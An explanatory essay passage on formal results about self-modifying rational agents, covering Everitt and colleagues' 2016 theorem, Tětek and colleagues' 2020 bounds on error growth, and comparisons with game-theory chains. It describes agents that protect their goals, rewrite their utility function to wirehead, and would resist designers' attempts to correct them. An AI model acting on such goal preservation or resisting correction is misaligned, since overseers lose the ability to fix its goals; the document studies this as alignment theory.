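An agent's predictions about itself matter even more if it can change how it will choose in future. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would protect its goals from change, because its future self is more likely to achieve goals it still has. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this claim into a theorem and shows that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

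In their model, the agent makes two choices at every timestep. It chooses an action in the world, and it chooses the policy or utility function that it will use from the next timestep on. It can make any such change at any time. The three kinds of agent differ in how they value the future:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change will affect its later actions? | Attitude to changing itself |
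|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | not necessarily | seeks it |
| Ignorant | the one it has now | no | indifferent |
| Realistic | the one it has now | yes | avoids harmful changes |

Suppose an agent whose goal is to win at chess finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the highest score. A hedonistic agent makes the change, because it will then be perfectly satisfied. An ignorant agent may or may not make the change, because it doesn't notice that it would then play worse. A realistic agent declines, because it judges by its present goal and foresees that its future self would no longer try to win.

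The theorem is that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will always act as well as if it had kept that policy. Besides the two conditions in the table, the theorem requires that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends directly on its changes to itself. The proof moves forward one timestep at a time. If a possible successor would do worse after some observation, the agent would see that choosing it lowers expected utility, so an optimal agent would not choose it. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent can reach by its own actions.

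*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a weaker result, for an agent that changes itself only if it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to break ties in any way. A realistic agent may therefore rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but never in a way that makes it worse at its original goal. This doesn't make the agent safe if its original goal was wrong, and it would also resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

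### Small errors that grow

The proof requires the agent to compare possible successors without error. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it falls slightly short. They considered four kinds of shortfall:

- The agent chooses slightly worse than it could, losing up to ε in expected long-run utility.
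- Its utility function is slightly wrong at each timestep.
- Its beliefs about what will happen next are slightly wrong.
- It discounts the future more heavily than it should.

The table shows the most each agent could lose from a given timestep onwards if it can rewrite itself. The utility at each timestep is between 0 and 1, and the correct discount factor is 0.99, so no agent could lose more than 100.

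| Shortfall | Limit at timestep 1 | Limit at timestep 301 | Limit at timestep 701 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses up to 0.1 worse than the best | 0.1 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Utility wrong by up to 0.001 per timestep | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.001 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Discounts by 0.98 instead of 0.99 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Errors in knowledge can cause very large losses of utility. For example, an agent that discounts by 0.98 when the correct factor is 0.99 would rather have full utility for 35 timesteps and then nothing than have nothing for 35 timesteps and then full utility for ever. Under the correct factor, the first option is worth about 30 and the second about 70. But the limit on this loss doesn't rise with time, because an agent that maximises perfectly will choose successors that are just as good by its own slightly wrong standards.

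The agent that maximises imperfectly has no such protection. If γ is the discount factor, its largest possible loss at timestep t, averaged over what it might have observed by then, is the smaller of

ε / γᵗ⁻¹ and 1 / (1 − γ).

The first quantity grows exponentially because a loss of L at timestep t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹L when the agent chooses its first successor. A disaster far enough in the future can therefore count for less than ε.

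In Tětek and colleagues' worst case, the agent keeps replacing its policy with a slightly different one. With the numbers in the table, it could act perfectly for 688 timesteps and earn nothing after that. Valued from the start, this plan loses just under 0.1, which is within the permitted error. The same error would let the agent choose a successor that becomes useless after a one-in-a-thousand event, because a thousandth of 100 is also 0.1.

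An agent that couldn't modify itself and chose with the same accuracy at every timestep would never lose more than 0.1 from any point onwards. It would have to reconsider before timestep 689, and by then losing everything would no longer count as a small mistake. A self-modifying agent may already have replaced the part of itself that would have rejected that loss.

This matters for intractable problems because limited computation causes this kind of error. A planner that knows every probability and has the right goal may still fail to find the best action. A steeper discount makes planning easier but speeds up the possible deterioration. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same ε, the limit reaches its maximum by timestep 45, though that maximum is then only 10.

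Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case, not typical behaviour. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself freely and that nobody can correct it. An agent that really cares so little about the distant future loses at most 0.1 by its own standards. But the deterioration is a serious problem if its designers care about the long run and added the discount only to make planning feasible. An agent that knew about its own errors might be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but it could also make errors in reasoning about them.

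### How small a departure is enough

In each of these cases, the result for ideal agents depends on something being exact. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players must know exactly which round is the last. If there is instead a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one, so that the players expect 100 rounds, even ideal players can cooperate in equilibrium. Against grim trigger, a player who keeps cooperating expects a total payoff of 300, while one who defects now expects 5 + 99 = 104. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation as long as the chance of another round is at least one half.

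In the centipede game, a chance of just over one in seven that the other player will pass can be enough to change the first move, so the players must be almost certain about each other. For the self-modifying agent, any error above zero makes collapse possible if the agent runs for long enough. Greater accuracy delays the possible collapse only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.99, halving ε postpones it by 69 timesteps.

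Small departures have such large effects because each step in these arguments assumes that the previous one is settled. If the players doubt what will happen in the last round, they lose their reason to defect in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The self-modifying agent relies on each successor to choose the next one well, so one bad choice can affect every later successor.

Thornley's First Theorem has no such chain. The agent only has to rank carrying on against shutting down, so even large errors in its estimates may leave its choice unchanged.
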